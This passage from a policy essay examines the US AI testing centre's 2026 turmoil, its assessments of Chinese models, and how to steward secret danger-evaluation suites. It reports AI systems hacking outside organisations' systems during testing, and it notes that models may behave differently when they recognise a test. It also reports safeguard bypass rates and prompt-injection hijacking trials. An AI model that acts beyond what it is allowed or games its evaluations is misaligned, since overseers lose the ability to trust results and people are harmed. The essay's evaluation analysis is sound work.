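In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House had him removed four days later, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

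On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test the companies' models before and after release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities. Later that month the Commerce Department took the section on the new agreements off its website without explanation. Copies had already gone out by e-mail, and one of these, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is still online. There is no sign that any of the agreements ended.

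### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. Separately, the order told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking skills (quoted in Budd 2026, a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd). The NSA's director would decide when to share results with AI developers and researchers.

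On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The centre could still test models and share its findings with other agencies. As Gizmodo points out, the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact terms are unknown.

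Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, and published the letter four days later. He accepted that the NSA should have a role, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The government's new testing scheme was no more open. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, its measures, or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

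### What the centre published afterwards

CAISI was publishing assessments of models again by mid-July.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese open-weight model |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute | A Chinese model about to become open-weight |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | A Chinese open-weight model |
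| 28 October | DualChem | A chemistry benchmark |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on "uplift" | How to measure the extra ability that people gain from AI |

The company Scale, not the centre, published DualChem through a partnership between the two (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST's November guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was open for public comment until February 2027.

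All three models were Chinese, but the lack of reports on American models after June could simply be a continuation of the centre's earlier practice, rather than a sign that officials had narrowed the instruction to American models. NIST's list of the centre's publications shows no report devoted to an American model between Trump's return to office and the June instruction. In that period the centre reported on several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

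The GLM-5.2 report also gives detailed scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that prompted much of the government's concern. So by July, at least, the instruction did not cover every result about an American model.

The simplest explanation is that officials allowed reports on Chinese models, either as a general exception or one at a time. The GLM-5.2 report is slight evidence that officials approved each report separately. The centre completed the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The report has the earlier date on its cover but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day of release. That editing could have been part of a political review, or it could have been routine.

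CAISI resumed publishing more than two weeks before the White House finished its framework, and so before the whole order had taken effect. This was 17 days after Budd's office released his letter, which had praised CAISI's work on Chinese models in particular. The letter may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove it. No official has publicly lifted the instruction.

By early November, the centre had gone seven weeks without a new assessment of any model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from that time, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, but this was too broad given the reports of July and September.

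### Secrecy or public science

The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's Mythos made this concern more urgent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic article (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

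A detailed public report on such a model could help an attacker by showing which model is best at a particular step of an attack, or which kinds of request get past the model's safeguards. A foreign government could also learn how far ahead American models are, and a hostile government might try harder to steal them.

Budd argued that published findings help later researchers and the many outside groups that test AI, and can help businesses avoid insecure products. As an example, he cited the security weaknesses that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the method, a benefit his letter doesn't mention.

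Security can justify withholding some details, but not everything. A report can give a model's overall score and the method behind it without printing a working attack. If testers find a flaw in a closed model's safeguards, they can tell the developer and publish after the developer fixes it. Secrecy protects an open-weight model much less, because anyone can download the model and run the same tests.

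Security may not have been the only motive. The Journal's sources described a dispute over who should do the testing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened.

### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, so no test questions went to the developer, Z.ai. To check their installation, staff reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. They also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower.

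The centre tested American models through the companies' own online services. In the capability tests, the strongest of these models ran without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because a refusal would otherwise have looked like a lack of skill.

The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Test | Available to | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
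|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking a browser's code | Everyone | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | CAISI only | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | Everyone | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | Everyone | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school mathematics | Everyone | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

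GLM-5.2 was only about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the software test SWE-bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench, a private software test. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

Leaked questions or tuning to popular tests could explain this pattern. But the two tests involve different work, and SWE-bench Verified was so worn out that OpenAI had stopped using it five months earlier. Outsiders can't examine PortBench to find out which explanation is right. The mathematics test had no room left to separate any of these models.

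CAISI combined its test results using item response theory, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, one scoring 400 points higher would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

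The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. When it worked as an agent, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it by making it follow instructions hidden in an e-mail or document.

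The safeguards comparison somewhat favours American models. CAISI tested them with the filters that their companies add to their services, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add. CAISI acknowledges that results could differ on Z.ai's service. The comparison is realistic for an attacker who downloads the weights, but less so for a customer who uses Z.ai's website.

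### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI published the next assessment jointly, only a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on this network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone had given it a way in. They warned that the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

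In the joint report, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI's own report earlier that month had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent, plus or minus 0.9 points. Different settings may explain the gap, but the joint report doesn't mention any. Kimi K3 is clearly ahead on either figure, but anyone comparing GLM-5.2's score from one report with a later model's score from the other could be misled by 2 or 3 points.

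In September CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues agreed that it was strong at building attacks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so CAISI's assessment of the model's abilities is a useful check from outside the industry.

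### Is the choice of models political?

A critic could fairly object that the government publishes the faults of Chinese models but withholds those of American models. The choice of subject is political in the sense that the centre's tasks include tracking competition with China. Budd praised its reports for showing how Chinese models compare with "U.S. offerings" and for steering businesses away from Chinese platforms that he considers unsafe.

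There are also ordinary reasons for the choice. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and China produces the strongest ones. The centre's access to closed American models depends on voluntary agreements, and companies might be less willing to offer unreleased models if the government published the weaknesses it found. A company can't withdraw a model's weights once it has released them, so users of open-weight models particularly need warnings.

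The findings themselves look sound. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was more resistant to hijacking than other open models CAISI had tested. Neither finding would be an obvious choice for propaganda. The British institute, UK AISI, reached a similar result in its own analysis, which found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The two institutes work together and share some tests, so the British result isn't fully independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that CAISI adjusted its scores for political reasons.

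The published reports can be accurate and still give a misleading picture, because someone who read them all would learn a lot about how safeguards on Chinese models fail and very little about how those on American models do. Publishing even a short, delayed summary for each American model tested would correct much of this imbalance.

### "Super intelligence" and the written record

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, and in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 he announced "super intelligence" as the replacement for "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the executive order that followed on 29 September, which required the executive branch to use the new term, as far as the law allows, and to "not acknowledge" the old one. CAISI became the Center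 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The order changed only the name, since it defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that is far better than people at almost everything. A future reader of an old NIST report on testing "SI systems" could easily think the agency had been testing such a system in 2026.

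The centre's tasks have otherwise barely changed. Its current list replaces "AI" with "SI" and differs from the June 2025 list in one other phrase. The 2025 list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs TREC, as a partner in helping industry develop standards, whereas the current one mentions only "NIST staff".

Some of the replacement seems to have been mechanical. On the web page for its tests of systems that generate text and images, NIST now describes "an super intelligence testing and evaluation (T&E) program" and refers to content that is "super intelligence generated".

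Mistakes like these are harmless, but changes to old pages can confuse the record. NIST published the page now titled *Super intelligence* in June 2017 and last changed it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page's metadata, which citation software reads, combines the new title with the old date. A researcher who cites the page automatically will therefore date the phrase to 2017, nine years before NIST adopted it. Some links on the page still lead to addresses that contain "artificial-intelligence".

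NIST has mostly left its dated reports unchanged, so its publication list includes work by the same centre under three names. Earlier papers were numbered in the NIST AI 800 series, while the November draft is SP 2400-801. Elsewhere on the site, NIST lists a request for comments on "artificial intelligence" in cybersecurity alongside the new "super intelligence" items. Anyone looking for all of NIST's publications on testing AI now has to try several search terms.

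An agency that renames a page could easily prevent this by keeping a copy of the old version and adding a line with the original title and the date of the change. The British institute had less trouble in 2025 because it changed only one word of its name and kept its initials.

Not everyone has adopted the term. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that the next Congress would do the same. If Lieu is right, NIST's publications and the laws that govern its work will use different words for the same technology.

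### Who runs the centre?

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, adds that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. Budd had therefore sent his letter to the people who could act on it. According to the Associated Press story, by early November staff were reporting to the White House and the centre had no permanent leader.

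Close ties to government don't necessarily harm a testing body. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute's links with other parts of government help it influence decisions. The institute has also continued to publish.

The American centre lacked that sort of influence. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested one of them only days before that model went offline. Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which was mostly a contest between the president's advisers. Closer ties with the White House could help the centre's findings reach the people who decide. But those people also control what the centre publishes,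 so outsiders can't tell whether a report is missing because it was dangerous, unfinished or embarrassing.

The centre's technical work has changed less than its name and management. In mid-2026 two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, was still its head of AI safety. The centre kept its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it was renamed in 2025, although it later renegotiated the terms. It is less clear whether its experienced staff will stay under the new arrangement.

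### What a law would protect

Congress has never set out the centre's duties in law, so an administration can rename, reorganise or close it without congressional approval. The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a centre at NIST to test American and foreign models, make voluntary agreements with developers, and publish standards and guidelines. Its director would be included in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council.

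The text leaves most of the centre's problems of 2026 untouched.

| Event | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Removal of Burns after four days | No. The Secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
| Deletion of the agreements announcement | No. The bill doesn't require the centre to publish its agreements |
| Pause in model assessments | Probably not. The director "may" publish assessments but doesn't have to |
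| Staff reporting to the White House | Unclear. The centre would belong to NIST, but the bill has no rule against outside direction |
| New name | Partly. The legal name would stay, but officials could use another in public |
| Closure | Yes, but only for five years, after which the law would expire |

The bill would also require the centre to get a company's consent before publishing information the company had given it. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it might let them block the most useful parts of a report. The centre would have no power to regulate. It could hire up to 15 experts at higher pay than government rules normally allow, and its budget could rise modestly.

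The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The bill's entry for the law's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security", apparently by mistake.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also override some state laws. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

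The science committee took up the narrower bill in late June 2026, while the broader one was still a draft that nobody had introduced. Neither appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, so supporters would have to start again in the Congress elected in November.

A new version could protect the centre better by requiring it to publish a summary of every assessment within a fixed time. It could let the centre withhold dangerous details, but require it to tell the relevant congressional committees whenever it did so. It could also give the director a fixed term and require the Secretary to explain any early removal in writing. The firing of the labour statistics commissioner showed that a fixed term doesn't guarantee that a director will stay. A publication deadline might be more effective, because outsiders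 would notice when the centre missed it.

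## How much of this carries over to frontier safety evaluations?

Even if a law backed it, CAISSI would be testing something quite unlike a search engine or a speech recogniser, but several of NIST's older practices still suit the job.

Neutral scoring matters more than it did in 1987, because a developer that scores its own test for dangers can use the result to justify releasing a product. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that nobody relies on carmakers alone for crash tests. It says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. That is an overstatement, since the American and British institutes also test models, but they need a company's consent to test a model before its release.

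Written procedures carry over too. In 1987, Pallett set out what laboratories could and could not do with the test sentences. NIST has begun to do the same for language models with AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that was open for comment until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and the agency hopes testers will adopt its advice voluntarily.

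Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and calls for public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor set up the American testing centre at NIST and now runs an AI company. A steward can publish its method and still keep the questions secret, so the call for public benchmarks need not conflict with the need for secrecy. TREC, for example, announces its tasks and schedule months before anyone outside sees a test topic.

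The White House has not published the method of its testing framework. A group sued the government for records and received 132 pages, but these revealed the method only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Until the method is public, outsiders cannot judge what passing the test means.

### Where the analogy fails

TREC could lose several of its 73 groups without much harm, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a safety test loses one of its main subjects if any of them withdraws. The American framework is voluntary, although Stanciuc notes that it came only weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Testers who need a company's permission to test its next model have a reason to go easy on the current one.

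Customers may have more influence over developers than testers do, as with NIST's face recognition tests. The General Services Administration buys goods and services for the federal government, and NIST lists an agreement between it and CAISI to support testing when agencies buy AI. That could create similar demand for testing, though federal purchases may be too small a part of a leading developer's business to determine what it submits.

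The questions in a test of dangerous capabilities can also be hazardous. Leaked questions and model answers about dangerous pathogens might help somebody produce one, while a leaked telephone recording does little harm beyond spoiling a speech test. A steward therefore can't publish everything after each round the way TREC does, and has to rely on reviewers bound by confidentiality to find mistakes.

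Running the tests can also be dangerous. Taylor lists disclosures from the summer of 2026 that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. CAISSI has since published advice on preparing for and responding to such incidents.

Participants in TREC generally want a good score, so they work hard to get the best performance from their own systems. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a high score can lead to restrictions, so the developer may benefit from a low one. The tester then has to elicit the model's full capabilities, and the result depends heavily on how well they do it.

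*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published by Scale, a company that builds tests and testing systems, compared biology novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the benchmarks, and the novices with models did better on three of them.

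Yet the models often did better alone than the novices using them. A tester who looked only at the novices would have underestimated what the models could do for a more skilful user. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

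Tests of frontier models can stop being useful within months, whereas TREC-8 has lasted more than 20 years. In studies with human participants, the model may also be out of date before the study ends. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies, who described a tension between the usual assumptions of a controlled trial and AI systems that change quickly. The paper reports emerging solutions, including standard task libraries and versioned testing software, so that a later study can repeat an earlier one under the same conditions.

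Finally, a company loses little by doing badly at TREC, since nobody is allowed to advertise the rankings, but one that fails a danger test may have to postpone a release while its competitors go ahead. It therefore has a strong reason to dispute the questions or the scoring. The steward needs a quick way to hear such complaints without showing the company the hidden questions. The steward may also have little time for testing, since the American scheme allows at most 30 days of early access. That is long enough for an automatic test but hardly long enough to recruit and test a group of volunteers.

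### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, shows how far a new test of dangerous capabilities can follow the older approach. It came from an agreement that Scale and the centre signed in February 2025. The government chose chemistry, and officials and the centre's experts advised on the scope and types of question. The project continued through both of the centre's name changes, but took 20 months from agreement to publication.

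*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, written by chemistry experts and reviewed by evaluators with PhD-level knowledge. All are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help either legitimate research or someone planning harm. Many older safety tests use openly malicious requests, which a model can learn to refuse without getting better at judging ambiguous ones.

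Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67 per cent. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on dual-use tasks without a model and 48 per cent with one. If the tasks in the two tests were equally hard, people with a model did about as well as an average model did alone. The biology study showed a similar pattern.

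Models often recognised that a question was potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' ratings of each question's seriousness also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. So a model's warning about a danger does not show that it will withhold the answer.

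The number of questions, their general subjects and the overall results are public, but the test data is held out. Scale has described its findings in a research paper. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own tests.

Scale didn't say in its announcement who will maintain DualChem. Fenkell said the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions, but that doesn't settle who will replace leaked questions, correct the answers or decide when the test is no longer useful. Scale could do this, but it builds tests for private companies as well as governments, and might hesitate to report a damaging result about a customer. CAISSI would be more neutral. Without a written arrangement, maintenance could stop when the people who built DualChem move to other projects.

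### NIST's draft on uplift

DualChem's comparison of chemists with and without a model is a measurement of uplift, the help that people get from AI beyond what they could already do. CAISSI's draft of November 2026 sets out practices for such measurements. In a typical study, testers:

1. recruit people with similar training;
2. assign them at random to work with the AI model or without it;
3. give both groups the same tasks and the same time;
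4. compare their results.

NIST has published the draft for comment. The draft offers guidance, not a ready-made test, so whoever runs a study has to supply the tasks and decide which to withhold. CAISI, which issued the draft, will presumably revise it after the comments, but has no equivalent duty to maintain other people's tasks. Academics have proposed their own rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines, drawn from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology.

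Choosing the comparison group is difficult. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring the risk a model adds beyond the tools a given person already has. This is sensible for a decision about one model, but those tools keep improving, so the baseline changes over time.

Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and 30 per cent can with this year's best model, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Two years later, anyone can download a model that gets 30 per cent of novices through the task, and a new model gets 40 per cent through. The new model's uplift over existing tools is only 10 points, although four times as many novices succeed as with the internet alone. A steward that reported only the latest uplift would show a falling trend while the danger grew. To avoid this, the steward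 could also keep a comparison group that uses no AI, for as long as it can find people willing to work that way.

### A ten-year design for one suite

The illustrative design below is for a suite of 1,200 biology questions that tests whether a model has knowledge needed for a particular kind of dangerous work. No steward has proposed this design, and its thresholds and costs are invented.

| Part | Questions | Who can read them | Use |
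|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 200 | Everyone | To show developers and the public what the test is like |
| Four hidden blocks | 800 (200 in each) | The steward's testers and a few outside reviewers | To score every model, with one block replaced each year |
| Linking set | 200 | A few of the steward's staff | To compare results from distant years |

The samples have to be harmless enough to publish, so they can't represent the most sensitive parts of the test. Outside reviewers should therefore check whether the hidden questions are as fair and carefully written as the published ones.

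The steward writes 1,200 questions before the first year. At the start of each year from the second to the tenth, it replaces the oldest hidden block, which requires nine new blocks, or 1,800 questions. The total is 3,000 if the samples and linking set stay the same. If reviewers reject a quarter of the drafts, experts have to write 4,000. At $1,000 for each accepted question, the questions would cost $3 million over ten years, or $300,000 a year, which is less than IFP's estimate of what CAISI spends on one technical employee.

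This count assumes that the steward can keep the questions secret while it tests closed models, for example in a secure enclave. If it has to send the questions to developers' computers, and shows each developer a block only once, a developer that releases four models a year will use up all four blocks every year. The steward would then need 800 new hidden questions a year, and its ten-year total would rise from 3,000 to 8,400. Each model's score would also depend on 200 questions instead of 800, which doubles the standard error from 1.4 points to 2.8 for a model that gets 80 per cent right.

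Consecutive years share three hidden blocks, so the steward can compare their results directly. By the fifth year, the steward has replaced every block from the first, so it uses the linking set for longer comparisons. It runs this set in years one, four, seven and ten, and only on models it can keep on its own computers, such as open-weight ones. Even secret questions can become easier, as NAEP's acid rain question did, if new research puts the answers into textbooks that later models learn from.

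#### When to retire it

Before the first round, the steward tests people who already have the relevant skills. Suppose it finds that anyone able to do the dangerous work would score at least 80 per cent. If a model scores above this, the steward has to examine it by other means.

The suite needs a successor before most new models set off the alarm. The steward starts building one when any model scores 60 per cent. The steward retires the suite for frontier models when models from three developers score above 80 per cent in the same year, but keeps it for smaller models. If a block leaks or reviewers find that more than 5 per cent of its answers are wrong, the steward withdraws it at once.

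WMDP-Bio, a real test of almost the same size, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could have dangerous uses. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4 per cent on it, gpt-oss-120b 86.3, Qwen3-Coder 83.2 and Code World Model 78.1. The first three come from different developers, so a suite this easy would meet the retirement rule in its first year, even though these open models are no longer among the strongest.

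New blocks should match the difficulty of the old ones. If each block were harder than the last, a model could fail the questions and still be able to help with the dangerous work. The successor should test something closer to that work, such as planning an experiment or finding out why one has failed.

The suite may stop being useful for the most advanced models long before its tenth year. Its written procedure, trained reviewers and agreements with developers could then carry over to its successor. TREC has lasted in much the same way.

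#### Who holds the keys

The steward keeps a working copy of the hidden questions to run the test. It also makes an encrypted archive of all the questions, answers, software and past results, and stores copies in three places. It divides the decryption key into three parts, any two of which can open the archive. The steward, a government institute in another country and a national academy of sciences each hold one part, so no developer or minister holds any.

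A written agreement names the foreign institute as successor. If the steward closes or fails to publish two annual rounds in a row, the institute and the academy combine their parts of the key and open the archive. A government that closes the steward might classify the questions or forbid the staff to hand them over, so the steward has to update the archive after each round.

The successor could test open-weight models straight away. It could test closed models only if the developers' original agreements had named it too, and companies might object to giving unreleased models to another government. It would also need people who knew why the steward had made its decisions. Asking one of the successor's staff to take part in each annual round would require few resources and would mean that somebody there had already run the test.

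### Who should be the steward?

| Candidate | Access to models | Secrecy | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Good, through agreements with developers | Strong | Public budget | Exposed to its own government |
| International network | Depends on its members | Varies between members | Members' budgets | No one government controls every member |
| Non-profit such as METR | Depends on developers' goodwill | Moderate | Mostly donations | Free of ministers, but needs donors and access |
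| Industry consortium such as MLCommons | Good for members' models | Difficult among competitors | Members' fees | Developers take part in decisions |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Good if developers join | Depends on many auditors | Fees from companies that join | Companies don't choose their auditors |

A national institute can work with classified information about biological weapons, which a private tester may never see, and it can warn other parts of the government before it publishes anything. Fenkell credits the government with knowledge of risks and an ability to bring people together that Scale lacked. The main argument against using a national institute is that officials told the American centre to pause its reports in 2026. A biology suite could keep running under such an order without being of any use to the public.

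Government testing bodies, including the American one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of key practices and open questions for measurement. If several members ran the same suite, no single government could easily suppress a result. Such cooperation can be quick: the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's release.

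That assessment involved only two closely allied governments and a model whose developer was about to publish the weights. A larger group might take much longer to agree on what to publish about a leading company in a member's country, and some members might be unwilling to share questions about biological weapons with the rest. The network is better placed to agree on common methods than to run a secret evaluation suite.

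METR can publish when a government would rather it didn't. It has revised its own suite, which shows it can do some of the hardest work of a steward. But that suite consists mostly of software tasks, so METR would need new staff and secure premises to handle dangerous biology. It also can't make a developer cooperate. A non-profit that relies on donations could face a gap between grants like the one that threatened CASP.

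MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, produces AILuminate, the safety test that Google DeepMind used in its pilot with secret questions. Developers who helped set the rules may be more willing to accept the results, and a consortium with many members doesn't depend on any one company's fee. The reserve questions in that pilot show that a consortium can keep some of its material unseen. But if a result would delay a member's product, the members could agree on a threshold that none of their models reaches, or let an embarrassing test lapse. TREC's company volunteers have far less reason to do either, because little depends on the scores.

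NIST has announced a consortium with six task groups on measuring AI. Companies could contribute methods and questions through a body like this while the agency kept control of the scoring.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would divide the work differently. Congress would create a federal body to accredit and oversee private auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. At present, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another after a harsh report. Having the clearinghouse assign auditors would remove much of the pressure this puts on them.

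The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which it believes will erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could change the accreditation rules or appoint someone who favoured lenient auditors. The fees are also voluntary, so a company that disliked the results might leave and stop paying.

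Accrediting auditors doesn't give them a test to run, either. Nobody could compare the results if every auditor wrote its own questions, but if they all used the same hidden suite, each auditor who could read it would be another possible source of a leak. The clearinghouse would still need a steward to keep the questions and run them on the auditors' behalf.

For a biology suite, a national institute is the strongest candidate because neither METR nor MLCommons could easily match its access to classified information. The British institute is currently a safer choice than CAISI because it has more money and a record of continued publication. Either would be more trustworthy if an outside group such as METR checked its methods and a foreign partner could continue the work.

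### Copies in several countries

Keeping copies of a test suite in other countries protects it if its home institute is closed, has its budget cut or is ordered not to publish. It also allows two institutes to run the same test separately and compare results, which can expose mistakes as well as political interference. Shared records of the exact settings would help explain gaps like the one between the two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2.

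Each additional institute that can read the questions also raises the risk of a leak. If each institute has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in any year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is 18 per cent with one institute and 45 per cent with three. For questions about biological weapons, the added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of a second opinion.

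Encrypting the copies and splitting the key between the partners reduces this problem, because neither partner can read the archive alone. The partners can then preserve the suite but can't use it to check the steward's results. The steward could still get some outside checking by inviting the foreign institute's staff to watch a round and rerun part of it on the steward's own computers.

Countries may also fall out over ten years, so the agreement should specify what happens to a partner's copy and its part of the key if that partner leaves. The steward can create a new archive with a new key, but it can't force a former partner to delete its old copy. It would then have to treat the questions in the old archive as less secure and replace the most sensitive ones first.
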